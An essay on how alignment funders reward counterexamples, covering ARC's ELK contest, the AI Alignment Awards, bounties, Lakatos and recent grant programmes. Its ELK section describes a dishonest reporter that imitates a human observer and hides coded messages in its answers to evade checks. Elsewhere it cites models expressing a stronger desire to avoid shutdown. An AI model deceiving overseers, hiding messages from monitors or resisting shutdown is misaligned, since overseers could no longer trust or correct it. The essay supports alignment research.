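In 2022 ARC spent more than four times as much on its contest for ELK proposals. It could already break every strategy it had thought of, so it let proposals win without solving the problem. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for a proposal that handled every counterexample ARC had described so far, so that a breaker would need a new assumption about the test case to defeat it. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

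ARC's own researchers found the counterexamples to proposals. An outsider could be paid for a counterexample only by submitting it with a proposal, but the proposal could be a broad, vague idea, and the entrant could then show why that whole category of solutions couldn't work.

The standard for winning could rise during the contest. If several people sent in similar ideas, ARC might post the idea with a counterexample, which every later entry had to handle. ARC had also paid $11,000 in total for four older proposals and added their counterexamples to its list. Two people with the same idea could therefore earn different amounts if one sent it in a few weeks after the other. This is reasonable if the aim is to pay for progress, but it makes the prizes a poor guide to how good each proposal was.

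The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reported $70,000 in prizes for the first 30 proposals. ARC would have given Holden Karnofsky another $15,000, but he was ineligible because he sat on its board. By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total. This covered 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each and 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, but no $50,000 prize.

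Sam Marks won $20,000 in the first half, and ARC later listed his proposal under the strategy of making the reporter continuous. A series of thieves might each put a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera, each faster than the last. Eventually one puts the screen up between two frames, so the video shows nothing wrong. An honest reporter's answers barely change between the last visible attempt and the first invisible one, but a reporter that imitates a human observer suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". The builder can therefore penalise reporters for sudden changes. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely alters the stored text but greatly changes what it describes, so the honest reporter may be the one whose answers jump.

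### How a hidden code earned $1,000 or at least $5,000

ARC's treatment of proposals that reward a reporter for informative answers shows most clearly how it applied its bar. A reporter that imitates a human observer gives the same answer whenever the video is the same, so a builder might reward reporters whose answers vary more. ARC had already listed a counterexample to this, in which a dishonest reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a different story each time, always one that fits the video. The best of these proposals received an honourable mention.

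A stronger version rewards answers that are useful to a second AI, such as one that tries to guess the predictor's internal state from them. Random stories may be of little use to a second AI with limited computing power. But the reporter can hide a code in its answers, which is called steganography. It might write "the diamond is safe" for 0 and "the diamond is secure" for 1, and twenty such choices can carry any of about a million messages. It can also send information through its answers to questions that people can't settle. ARC believed that channels like these are essentially always available, so a breaker who relied on them made no extra assumption about the world. Proposals that failed this way received only an honourable mention.

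Some entrants closed these channels by removing the reporter's choice of wording or allowing only a few possible answers. They also required the answers to be consistent, so that the reporter couldn't invent each one separately. The reporter then has to hide its message in the choice of a whole story that fits the video and never contradicts itself. ARC conceded that this might take too much computation. The attack would work only if the reporter could vary some facts, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, without affecting its other answers.

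A builder can deal with the moon by not asking about it. But if tampering is possible, the video doesn't settle many relevant facts, including whether anyone has tampered, and the reporter might use those facts instead. The Alignment Research Center judged this to be "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world", so these proposals won prizes of at least $5,000.

ARC considered both versions broken. It paid the second group at least five times as much because its own breaker had to assume more to defeat them. This is a sensible measure of progress under a worst-case standard, but judges must decide when an assumption is new, which was sometimes hard. Several entrants proposed to penalise a reporter for reading too many of the predictor's activations, the numbers inside its network. ARC replied that working out what a person will believe may take fewer activations than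 working out the truth. It had already used an argument with the same structure against a similar penalty, though the two weren't technically the same counterexample. ARC called it "a little bit ambiguous" whether these proposals deserved a prize. It mostly avoided having to decide, because most of them had other features that took a more complicated counterexample to defeat.

ARC also gave prizes to proposals that it may not have broken. One was to compress the predictor's state so that a reporter could still answer questions but couldn't tell what a person would believe. ARC's counterexample, in its simplest form, requires the AI to list every possible world, and ARC said it wasn't clear whether this was feasible. ARC also admitted that its standards had been slightly inconsistent between the two halves of the contest, and that it had no doubt made plenty of mistakes, which it didn't plan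 to correct because it lacked the time.

Several entries contained counterexamples that were new to ARC, but ARC didn't say how much, if anything, it paid for them. It grouped the winners by the strategy they proposed, so all of this prize money counts as payment for building strategies.

### The AI Alignment Awards

The 2023 contest covered the shutdown problem and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but isn't the one its designers intended. The organisers asked for novel contributions rather than finished solutions, so an impossibility proof could compete on equal terms. They received 118 submissions and gave seven final prizes, worth $61,000, plus a few honourable mentions of $1,000.

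| Winner | Award | Work | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thornley | $16,000 | Two theorems on the shutdown problem and a proposed design | Building, borderline |
| Snyder | $11,000 | An impossibility proof | Breaking |
| Ruthenis | $11,000 | A mathematical account of how training produces the wrong goal | Neither |
| Perez, Ringer, Lukosiute and Nguyen | $6,000 | Tests of language models, written by language models | Neither, borderline |
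| Nelson | $6,000 | A reason for agents to accept shutdown and correction | Building |
| Oitavén de Sousa | $6,000 | Simplified explanations of an agent, trained alongside it | Building |
| De Font-Reaulx | $5,000 | Predicting human values from their structure | Building |

Nate Soares, the first author of *Corrigibility*, commented on the entries that won the two largest shutdown prizes. He liked that Thornley had broken the problem into finer assumptions and argued coherently about which of them a designer could weaken, but he wanted the entry to be much more concise and to say more about what happens when an agent breaks the standard axioms of rational choice. He praised Snyder for a fairly minimal result that engaged with the problem technically. He expected people to apply that result to later proposals by asking which of its two conditions a proposal gives up and how the designer justifies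 that. He added that impossibility results have often revealed ways forward by showing which constraints matter.

So Soares valued the refutation largely because it would help builders. He didn't explain in his comments why the two awards differed by $5,000. Unlike Snyder's entry, Thornley's included a proposal, but it also had more theorems.

Ruthenis won as much as Snyder. John Wentworth, another judge, said that Ruthenis's proposal wasn't particularly promising, as Ruthenis recognised, but showed an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. Similarly, the judges of the first AI Alignment Prize gave Maxwell $2,000 although they said they weren't fans of his overall proposal. Builders can evidently win money for a proposal the judges don't believe in if it contains an interesting idea.

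The entry from Perez and colleagues is a borderline case because it included evidence against a widely used method. They found that more training with human feedback made language models express a stronger desire to avoid being shut down. The judge who commented, Richard Ngo, mainly praised them for starting to automate such tests.

### Bounties on one's own work

In 2018, Christiano paid people to find flaws in his preferred approach to alignment, through a contest separate from the AI Alignment Prize. In *Prize for probable problems*, he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that the approach, which centred on iterated amplification, was doomed. Iterated amplification gives human raters AI assistants.

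He already knew of many possible problems, so one more wouldn't impress him much. He wanted critics to describe a problem, try the plausible responses and show that the natural repairs systematically fail. Strange assumptions were acceptable, as in his later worst-case work. He didn't promise that his decisions would be fair or defensible.

Wei Dai won $5,000 for a post and the discussion around it, about how hard it is to learn corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction) in small pieces. The commenter eric_langlois won $3,000 for an intuitive argument that combining assistants into a system more secure than its parts would be harder than it looks. Another commenter, William_S, won $2,000 for clearly explaining a design constraint that would make people less optimistic. Christiano counted this explanation as clarification rather than a new observation.

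By his own descriptions, none of these showed that every natural repair fails. He had promised to give away at least $10,000, so he would have paid the best critics even if their arguments were weak. He said the process had clarified his thinking, but he didn't say that anyone had persuaded him to abandon the approach. Three years later he published his own story of how such methods could fail.

*Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a 2019 proposal for an advanced AI that wouldn't seek power, came with a prize for readers who found errors in it. Unusually, if one commenter found an error and another corrected it, the author expected to give both a similar prize.

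A bounty can also fail to reward the counterexample that turns out to matter. In 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell offered $500 for a proof of a conjecture about natural latents, which are variables that capture what two sets of observations have in common. For two sets of 500 rolls of the same die, one such variable is the die's bias. They conjectured that whenever a noisy variable approximately captures what the sets have in common, a variable that is almost fully determined by the observations captures it nearly as well. They said they might pay part of the bounty for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out any similar conjecture.

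In August, Wentworth and Lorell announced that they had proved the conjecture, and closed the bounty. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen then spent about 20 hours working through the proof and several more days confirming that one step was fatally flawed, according to *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. With Lorell's help, Harwood and Gillen strengthened their counterexamples until they could show that the error in that step could grow without limit. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Lorell (2025) credited them with showing that he and Wentworth had been wrong.

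The bounty's terms covered a proof of the conjecture or a counterexample to it, but not a flaw in somebody's proof. A grant from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency paid for Harwood's part in their later attempts to prove the conjecture. In 2026 Lorell used language models to produce a computer-checked proof of it. In the flawed proof, the second variable's error was at most 9 times the first's. The bound in Lorell's proof was weaker, at 1,771 times, and he and others have since reduced it to 96.

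Contests for critiques of other people's proposals have been small. *AI-Plans.com 10-day Critique-a-Thon* offered $500 in prizes, including $200 for the winner, and a later contest on the same website offered $1,000 in total. One forum user offered $1,000 on a profile page to anyone who changed the user's view, but had no takers. The user suspected that critics gain little status from refuting ideas. A simpler explanation is that people didn't know about the offer, as was true of one person who replied.

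### The share that went to breaking

| Contest | Total | Breaking | Breaking and borderline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | $60,000 | $0 | $15,000 |
| ELK contest | $274,000 | $0 | $0 |
| AI Alignment Awards, final prizes | $61,000 | $11,000 | $33,000 |
| Total | $395,000 | $11,000 (3%) | $48,000 (12%) |

Adding Christiano's $10,000 bounty raises the shares to 5 and 14 per cent. Leaving out the ELK contest raises them more, to 9 per cent of the money in the other two contests, or 40 per cent with the borderline awards. There is a good case for leaving it out, since ARC asked for proposals and its staff supplied most of the counterexamples. Their salaries also paid for breaking, but the table doesn't include them.

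The strict figure depends entirely on Snyder, who won the only award for breaking among the 24 in the AI Alignment Prize and the AI Alignment Awards. Even if judges gave one award in ten to breaking in the long run, there would be about a 29 per cent chance of seeing one or none among 24, assuming that each award is independent. We don't know how many people entered refutations. Breakers did very well in 2023 if only two or three of that year's 118 entries were refutations, but badly if 50 were.

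The contests aren't independent either. Christiano helped run the first round of the AI Alignment Prize, funded the other three, and headed ARC during the ELK contest. Those two contests account for 85 per cent of the money in the table, so the totals largely reflect what one researcher and his colleagues wanted to fund. Christiano presumably thought breaking was important, since he did so much of it himself.

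## How to tell a decisive counterexample from a nitpick

In its ELK contest, ARC paid more for a proposal if ARC's own breaker had to assume more to defeat it. A funder who wants to reward the breaker instead needs to know how much of the proposal survives. A decisive counterexample defeats the claim that the proposal depends on, and no easy repair removes it. A nitpick is also correct, but the main claim still stands or an easy repair restores it. To tell them apart, a funder has to know what the builder claimed and how hard the proposal would be to repair.

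### Redefining the terms or finding the faulty step

Mathematicians had difficulty telling decisive counterexamples from nitpicks long before anyone worked on AI. Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963) retells a dispute from the history of geometry as an argument in an imaginary classroom. The students have noticed that *V* − *E* + *F* = 2 for a polyhedron (a solid with flat faces), where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

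Their teacher offers a proof. The teacher imagines that the solid is hollow and made of thin rubber, cuts out one face, which lowers the total by 1, and stretches the rest flat on the blackboard. The teacher then draws diagonals until every region is a triangle and removes the triangles one at a time. If none of these later steps changes the total, the flattened figure has the same total as the last triangle, which is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Adding back the missing face gives 2.

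One student removes a triangle from the middle of the flattened cube. The network loses a face but no edges or corners, so the total changes. This refutes a step in the proof, but the cube still satisfies the formula. Lakatos calls such a case a local counterexample, and calls a case that refutes the conjecture itself a global one. Another student finds a global one, a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. The two surfaces together have 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4.

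A student called Delta replies that this is a monster, not a polyhedron, because a real polyhedron is a single surface. When somebody joins two pyramids along an edge, vertices minus edges plus faces equals 3 instead of 2, so Delta adds that exactly two faces must meet at every edge. For a picture frame the result is 0, and Delta needs another definition to exclude it. One exasperated student suggests defining a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula. Lakatos calls Delta's method monster-barring. It can save any conjecture, but the conjecture becomes less interesting each time.

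The alternative is to ask which step of the proof fails for the picture frame. The flattening step fails, because the hole through the middle stops the rubber from lying flat after someone cuts out a face. Corfield (2009), in *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist*, quotes Lakatos's name for such a step, the "guilty lemma", and his advice to build it into the conjecture as a condition. The formula then applies only to solids that pass the flattening step. Corfield notes that the formula did pick out a class worth separating from the rest, the solids that can be deformed into a ball. Sometimes a global counterexample contradicts none of the stated steps. The philosopher Gregory Currie explains that the proof must then depend on a hidden lemma, which the mathematician has to find and add as a condition.

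Both responses narrow the claim, so they can look alike. A funder can ask the builder where the argument uses the new condition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues could answer this when they restricted debate to stable arguments, because their proof fails without stability. A convenient definition can also protect a proposal from counterexamples before anyone raises one. For example, Thornley's coin-collecting agents looked almost perfectly useful because the researchers compared only runs of the same length.

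Redefinition is sometimes legitimate, though. Topologists, who study surfaces, accepted Delta's idea that a polyhedron is a surface. The teacher avoids disputes over definitions by looking for a counterexample that satisfies even the strictest definition proposed so far, as the picture frame did. A breaker can do the same if the builder has written the definitions down.

### When the problem survives

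The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. When it announced the prizes in 2000, either a proof or a counterexample could earn the money, according to Jaffe, its president at the time. Under the 2018 version of the institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, an answer in either direction counts as a solution to P versus NP or Navier–Stokes. For the other problems, the institute may award the full prize if a counterexample "effectively resolves the Problem". If the problem survives after being reformulated or having a special case removed, the institute may instead pay the counterexample's author a small award from other funds, leaving the $1 million for whoever solves the reformulated problem.

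An alignment funder could copy the Clay Mathematics Institute's separate fund, so that breakers and builders don't compete for the same money. The rest of its process is harder to copy. Each Clay problem has a fixed official description to compare a counterexample with, but an alignment proposal may exist only as a forum post, and its builder may have moved on within two years. The institute waits at least that long after publication and requires general acceptance among mathematicians. If it then decides that the work merits detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field.

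The distinction can also mislead, because the special case may be the one that matters. Debate survived the discovery of obfuscated arguments, but only by excluding long arguments in which every step is necessary. By Clay's standard, Barnes and Christiano might have earned only the small award, even if many important questions depend on such arguments.

### What the builder claimed

A breaker can easily refute something that nobody proposed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticised the idea behind iterated amplification in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He warned that he might be attacking his own "potentially straw misunderstanding" of it. A funder can reduce this risk by asking the breaker to state the claim in words that the builder accepts.

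Christiano wrote *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* in reply to *AGI Ruin* (2022), a pessimistic MIRI essay by Yudkowsky. He argued that anyone who wants to show that a research project will fail must address its strongest existing version, and then consider whether the objection will still be hard to overcome when future researchers know more.

It also matters whether the counterexample refutes the claim or only an argument for it. Harwood and Gillen's counterexamples were what Lakatos called local. They refuted a step in Wentworth and Lorell's proof about natural latents, but Lorell later proved the conjecture with a weaker bound.

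A local counterexample can matter more for an alignment proposal than for a mathematical conjecture. Euler had checked his formula on many solids before he tried to prove it, so there was still good reason to believe it when a proof failed. A proposal for aligning an AI that doesn't exist yet usually has no comparable evidence. If the argument is the only reason to trust the method, a counterexample to one step can remove the case for using it, even if the method would have worked.

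### Whether the assumptions hold together

A story about how a proposal fails usually needs several things to be true at once, and it doesn't work if they can't all be true together. Christiano's story about an AI that models the world atom by atom seemed possible until he noticed that the model would have to include the computer running it. Yudkowsky applied the same test to a proposal. His main objection to Christiano's scheme was that he couldn't see any "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" that would make the whole scheme work.

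If a story needs five independent things to happen, each with an 80 per cent chance, all five will happen only about a third of the time. But a funder who judges the story by that figure alone will underrate good breakers, because each added detail makes the particular story less likely while making it easier to see that the method *can* fail. The useful figure is the combined probability of all the failures that resemble the story.

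The worst-case standard makes these probabilities unnecessary, but most engineers claim only that a method will probably work. Abram Demski extended the builder-breaker game to such claims. The builder states the assumptions behind the claim and argues that they are probable, while the breaker still looks for counterexamples. A builder who considers a counterexample improbable must add an explicit assumption that rules it out. The players then judge whether the counterexample is plausible enough to make that assumption less probable than the argument requires.

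For example, a builder claims a method has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, because it depends on two independent assumptions that are each 95 per cent likely. The breaker describes a case the builder had overlooked, in which one assumption is false, and the builder estimates that this case has a 15 per cent chance of arising. That lowers the assumption's probability to about 81 per cent and the method's chance of being safe to about 77 per cent. The builder can no longer claim 90 per cent, although the breaker hasn't refuted the method.

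Demski also suggests counting how many assumptions could fail before a plan had no sound argument left. If a builder has three assumptions and three arguments that each use a different pair of them, any one assumption can be false and one argument will remain. A counterexample to one assumption does little damage to this plan, but it would be decisive if every argument depended on that assumption. Demski warns that a builder can inflate the count by including weak arguments.

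Turner, this time as the critic, objected in the comments that the game leads people to plan around one speculative danger after another, until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part" of the possible solutions. In his example, an AI is rewarded for approaching a diamond. A breaker points out that the AI might learn to pursue the reward process instead of the diamond, and everyone concludes that simple training with rewards won't work. Turner thought people should ask which conditions would produce each result. He conjectured that a network wouldn't model its own training in detail early on, so the first rewards might strengthen its interest in diamonds and keep it from learning to pursue the reward process.

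Demski replied that the builder is free to make this argument and can run an experiment as the next move. In his view, people who treat every counterexample as decisive and never go back to the proposal are playing the game badly. Turner accepted that he was criticising the game as he had known it, not its ideal version. They still disagreed about how much experiments could settle. Demski doubted that tests on existing systems would reveal much about far more capable ones. He suspected that a large enough network would already contain the unwanted motive in some form, so training would have to select against it.

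Turner's objection is strongest when a counterexample rests on an assumption that somebody could test cheaply. A funder should then pay for the test before giving up on the proposal. The objection is weaker against obfuscated arguments, because people had already produced them in real debates.

### What the cheapest repair costs

A counterexample is decisive if even the least damaging repair takes away something the builder can't do without. A repair may leave a proposal with fewer uses, add an assumption or require more computation. For instance, doubly-efficient debate requires too much computation for large problems, and prover-estimator debate doesn't cover unstable arguments.

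People are bad at predicting how hard a counterexample will be to fix. In Lakatos's classroom, the teacher answers the jigsaw objection by adding one word to the proof, so that students remove only *boundary* triangles, and calls this a trifling observation. A student then removes boundary triangles in an order that changes the total at the eighth step. The teacher can then only claim that some safe order exists, without explaining how to find it.

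The teacher's phrase comes from the mathematician Lhuilier, who made a similar correction to one of Euler's proofs and called it trifling. Euler had noticed the same problem, failed to find the correction, and given up the proof. A breaker who can't think of a repair therefore has only weak evidence that none exists. Similarly, MIRI researchers had looked for a coherent formula for corrigibility and failed, but Christiano didn't consider this much evidence that the idea was unworkable, because so few people had worked on the problem.

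A series of repairs is more informative than a single one. In his later work on science, Lakatos asked whether each new version of a theory predicted something its predecessors hadn't, and whether any of these predictions came true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives the example of Halley's comet, whose return astronomers predicted with Newton's theory. Lakatos contrasted these astronomers with Marxists, who in his view only explained away their failed predictions.

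An alignment proposal on paper makes few checkable predictions, so a funder can't apply this standard in full. But the funder can still reasonably ask whether a repair does anything besides remove the counterexample. The stability condition did, because Li and colleagues turned it into a measure of how sensitive an argument is to errors, then used that measure to prove a limit on debate.

### Broad objections and empty ones

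Demski wants breakers to rule out as many similar proposals as possible with each counterexample. A builder can escape a narrow objection by rewording the proposal, but rewording doesn't help against Snyder's impossibility proof, because every agent must violate one of its two conditions. Demski finds narrow objections encouraging, because a breaker who responds to a rough sketch with a fiddly technical point probably found the rest plausible, so the sketch deserves a more careful version. He admits this sign is unreliable, because a breaker may sense that a whole plan is doomed but be able to state only the technical points.

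Some objections apply widely only because they have no specific content. A commenter writing an Alignment Newsletter summary of Christiano's 2021 account of his method had trouble seeing how to exclude them. The commenter's basic worry about any algorithm was that its designers can't fully control what patterns of thought it learns or how these will behave in new circumstances, and a breaker could apparently raise that worry against every proposal.

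Christiano replied that this wasn't quite a failure story, because a story should end with "and then something bad happens". He might begin with a trivial version, in which the algorithm doesn't work and disaster follows, and then add detail, usually starting with what kind of model the training had produced and why it behaved well in training but could plausibly kill people later. Next he would try to refute his own story by looking for another model that did better in training or was easier to learn, since training might produce that one instead.

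The commenter then offered a template in which designers train a model but fail to consider some circumstance. The model learns a rule that works in every circumstance they considered but fails in the one they missed, which later arises. Even very capable designers will miss something, so *some* way of filling in the template must exist, and the commenter thought this met Christiano's standard of plausibility.

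Christiano said that he starts in roughly the same place, but then asks which features of the rule and the circumstance make the AI kill people. He conceded that this takes discretion. Nobody can specify a billion parameters one by one, so he asks for more detail a limited number of times and then accepts that the story is plausible enough. The commenter didn't disagree with the method, but doubted they could apply it without Christiano's intuitions.

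A template objection that fits every algorithm gives a funder no reason to prefer one to another. A funder can test an objection by substituting a different proposal, and the objection fails if it needs no changes. ARC used the human simulator against many proposals, but it passes this test because each time the breaker had to explain why that particular training method would favour it. Lakatos's teacher replies "Suspicion is not criticism" to students who merely distrust a step in the proof.

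Detail can also make a weak objection look strong. Anybody can calculate the losses from Carey's robot, whose formula has the wrong sign in 10 per cent of cases, but Carey chose that figure for the example, and it isn't an estimate of how often programmers make such mistakes. The vague worry about unforeseen circumstances may be entirely justified, but it calls for caution about all methods, so it is a poor reason to pay someone for refuting one of them.

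### Whether the builder has conceded

Builders usually know better than anyone how much a criticism damages their proposal. Debate's proponents narrowed their claims after Barnes and Christiano's experiments, which is good evidence that the flaw was serious. Agreement is weaker evidence when the builder doesn't give up any claims. Christiano told Yudkowsky that his objections to amplification were "all legitimate difficulties" and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them. But he didn't treat them as a refutation, and a builder who expects to solve a difficulty has no reason to.

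A builder who refuses to concede may also be right. If the Earth moves around the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift against distant ones, and critics of Copernicus could point out that nobody had seen this happen. The shift was too small for the instruments of the time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, astronomers kept his theory anyway and detected the shift in 1838, almost three centuries after he published. Astronomers also kept Newton's theory for decades after they noticed an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. That theory was wrong, although Lakatos thought they were right to keep it until Einstein offered a better one. Astronomers kept the theory in both cases, so their reaction could not have shown which anomaly was serious.

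### Who can judge

Yudkowsky doubts that funders can judge alignment work. In his MIRI essay, he wrote that the field has no "recognition function" for real progress, so a billion dollars would produce mostly noise. He thought that almost everyone in the field worked on problems where they could appear to succeed. He also thought that hiring brilliant people from other fields wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell good work from bad, and funders couldn't either unless he evaluated everything for them.

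He had a little more hope for a system in which funders would promise large rewards to anyone who turned out to have done good work, and would separately pay people in advance if they seemed likely to produce it. He also disliked leaving criticism to specialists. He wrote that in a world handling the problem well, key people would take responsibility for finding the flaws in their own plans.

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because researchers choose whatever is most tractable. But he disagreed that people couldn't verify an AI's contributions to fields such as alignment research, arguing that in almost every field, verifying a solution is much easier than generating one.

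This reply is especially convincing for refutations. Under the worst-case standard, a judge has to be satisfied that *no* plausible story defeats a proposal before accepting it, but needs to check only one case to accept a counterexample. A patient reader with no background in AI can work through the ranking of Snyder's four actions, or the threshold at which hiding an error becomes worthwhile, even though neither was easy to invent.

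Lakatos warns in a footnote that finding a mistake in an ordinary proof can take as much insight and luck as finding the proof, and that some mistakes have survived for decades. But a funder only has to check a mistake after the researcher looking for counterexamples has found it.

Judging whether a counterexample is decisive is harder than judging whether it is correct. A judge can check correctness by examining one case, but to call the counterexample decisive, the judge must be satisfied that no easy repair to the proposal exists. That is a claim about all possible repairs, just as "no plausible story defeats this proposal" is a claim about all plausible stories. Yudkowsky's doubt therefore applies more to whether funders can tell how much a counterexample matters than to whether they can recognise a correct one.

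It is easier to tell whether a counterexample is decisive after builders have had time to look for a repair. A funder could pay a modest amount once somebody has checked the counterexample, and more a year or two later if every repair has meant giving up much of what the proposal offered. Since the builder has the most reason to look for repairs and the breaker has the most reason to attack them, an outside expert would only have to decide what the surviving version had given up.

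### Two counterexamples scored

Obfuscated arguments are the strong example. In the weak example, the commenter objects to Snyder's proof on the grounds that sane pure bets can rank a virus that makes people love the AI above slower, careful studies.

| Test | Obfuscated arguments, against debate | The virus, against Snyder's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Does it defeat the claim? | Yes. Debate's proponents had hoped that AIs with realistic computing power could find the false step | No. Snyder proved that no agent can always meet both conditions, not that a safe agent should |
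| Are the assumptions plausible together? | Yes. People built such arguments in ordinary English, though nobody measured how often they fooled judges | Only partly. A virus that makes people love the AI would normally change the chance of shutdown |
| What does the cheapest repair cost? | Either competitiveness or all unstable arguments | Nothing, because the proof needs no repair |
| How much does it cover? | Recursive methods in which an honest opponent can't locate the mistake | Any goal that omits something people care about, with or without an off switch |
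| Is it specific enough to be wrong? | Yes. It includes a recipe that others can try | Yes |
| Did the builder concede? | Yes, and narrowed the claim | Snyder agreed that the conditions didn't cover everything, but had no reason to change the proof |

A funder shouldn't simply count the favourable answers. The virus example is vivid and specific, and it drew a partial concession, but it is a nitpick because it doesn't affect Snyder's claim. Obfuscated arguments also don't affect the 2018 theorem about debaters with unlimited computing power. They are still decisive against the original proposal, because its proponents relied on the hope that real AIs wouldn't need that power, and each repair has meant giving up something they wanted.

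## How grants and journals credit negative results

A funder can apply these tests only after someone has found a counterexample. That suits a prize contest, where entrants finish the work before the judges see it. A grantmaker has to pay before anyone knows whether the alignment proposal has a decisive flaw or whether the applicant would find it.

Grants move the risk of failure from the researcher to the funder. Suppose a researcher needs $50,000 to work for six months and has a one in five chance of breaking a particular proposal in that time. A prize would have to be worth $250,000 for the researcher to break even on average, and Snyder's $11,000 is far less. A funder that gives five such researchers $50,000 each should also expect to spend about $250,000 per flaw, but it can absorb the cost of four failed attempts, and most researchers can't afford one.

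A funder who awards a grant in advance has to judge a person and a plan instead of a result. Once paid, the researcher has less reason to keep looking for counterexamples, and may present a minor objection as decisive to have something to show. If the researcher finds nothing, the funder can't easily tell whether the proposal is sound or the search was lazy.

Some searches are also easier to plan than others. An experiment like Wen and colleagues' needs evaluators, computing power and a few months, which an applicant can budget for. Nobody could have planned when the idea behind Snyder's proof would come, so a contest was probably the better way to pay for it.

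### A large grant that allows for failure

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the research group Timaeus founded the nonprofit Resolution in 2026. Its chief scientist is Irving, who helped propose debate. Coefficient Giving gave Resolution $160 million, the largest grant discussed here, to speed up progress towards alignment methods that deserve more confidence, "or to find evidence and obstacles showing why alignment is hard". Resolution openly lists a negative result as a possible outcome of its work.

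The grant has a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Neither condition depends on the research results, so Resolution could spend two years finding only obstacles and still receive the whole amount.

Resolution's announcement doesn't define success, but its launch post gives some idea of what the founders mean. Resolution is making a range of theoretical and empirical bets, "all of which could fail". If any of them succeeded, people would have better reason, before training a superintelligent AI, to expect it to be aligned. The founders describe their goals as a mixture of trying for success and trying to exhibit obstacles, and add that they "will hope for success". So they set out to produce obstacles as well, though they don't count them as success.

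The founders give an example of a possible obstacle. Debate could have a safe equilibrium, in which both AIs are honest and neither would gain by changing its strategy, but ordinary training might never reach it. In that case, they write, debate would be useless. Guan and Hou used small models to try to find out whether training reaches such an equilibrium. If Resolution did the same with large models, Irving's own organisation might refute a proposal he has worked on for years. A grant that covers the whole organisation pays for that work without anyone having to decide whether it counts as developing a proposal or looking for counterexamples.

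The founders also gave a reason to stay independent of AI companies under the heading "We might need to yell". If they find only obstacles, they expect it to be easier to say so loudly from outside. But Resolution also hopes to raise at least ten times its initial target if it can show that it has explored many lines of research successfully. Future donors may or may not count a proof that some popular method can't work as successful exploration. The current grant protects Resolution from the pressure to show donors success only until it needs more money.

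Outsiders may also get a little of the grant, since its base includes a small budget for Resolution to fund good alignment research elsewhere. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. That is remarkably fast for $160 million, but the founders had strong reputations and proposed to build a lot, so the speed is weak evidence of how the same funder would treat a lone applicant who offered only to look for flaws.

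### How a search for flaws fits a government programme

The Alignment Project, which UK AISI runs with its partners, opened in July 2025 with £15 million and typically offered £50,000 to £1 million per project. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 of them and funded 60, at most 7.5 per cent of all applications. New partners brought the total funding to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

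UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* listed the five criteria that assessors would use in the first stage. The right-hand column below, which UK AISI did not write, assesses how a search for counterexamples would do on each.

| Criterion | What UK AISI wanted | How a search for counterexamples would do |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem that fits the fund's objectives | Well, if the target is a method the fund cares about |
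| Feasibility | Clear objectives, methods and expected outcomes | The method can be clear, but nobody can promise the outcome |
| Innovation | Originality beyond incremental improvements to existing work | Unclear, because the subject is somebody else's proposal |
| Actionability | Tangible outputs and a way for others to use them | Well if it finds something, less well if it doesn't |
| Team and resources | Expertise, a track record and a reasonable budget | Less well for breakers who have published only forum comments |

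The guidance doesn't mention critique, counterexamples or negative results. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* defines the scope as projects that "develop mitigations to safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems", and a counterexample isn't a mitigation. Assessors might still have accepted one. UK AISI encouraged people to apply if they were unsure whether their work was in scope, and it said when it announced the grants that the money would help researchers "stress-test ideas at scale". But the three projects it chose to describe in that announcement all develop something: an AI that is safe by design, better rules and incentives for AI systems, and a more predictable way to train them. Three projects out of 60 are too few to show what the rest are like.

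The Alignment Project's partners include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and UK AISI allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria. A researcher looking for counterexamples might therefore ask for money from a company whose methods they plan to attack. There is no evidence that any partner has marked down such an application, but an applicant could reasonably worry about it.

Flaws play a large part in how the programme chooses its problems. In 2025 UK AISI's alignment team, which ran the fund, published a plan to break alignment proposals down into "safety case sketches". A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and a sketch shows which claims still lack support. The team then planned to find specialists in other fields, such as complexity theory, and pay them to fill the gaps.

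UK AISI's safety case sketch for debate makes four claims: training has taught the AIs to play the debate game well, the game rewards correct answers if they play it well enough, they will behave similarly once people start using them, and being right most of the time is enough for safety. Obfuscated arguments could make the second claim false. UK AISI lists them as both a theoretical and an empirical problem. It wants a better protocol to solve the theoretical problem, and a dataset to test whether such arguments arise in practice when AIs debate.

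Five years after Barnes and Christiano published their counterexample, it has shaped what a government funds, but the money is for people who repair or measure the flaw. The team planned to find the gaps itself, as ARC's researchers did in the ELK contest, and to pay outsiders mainly for filling them.

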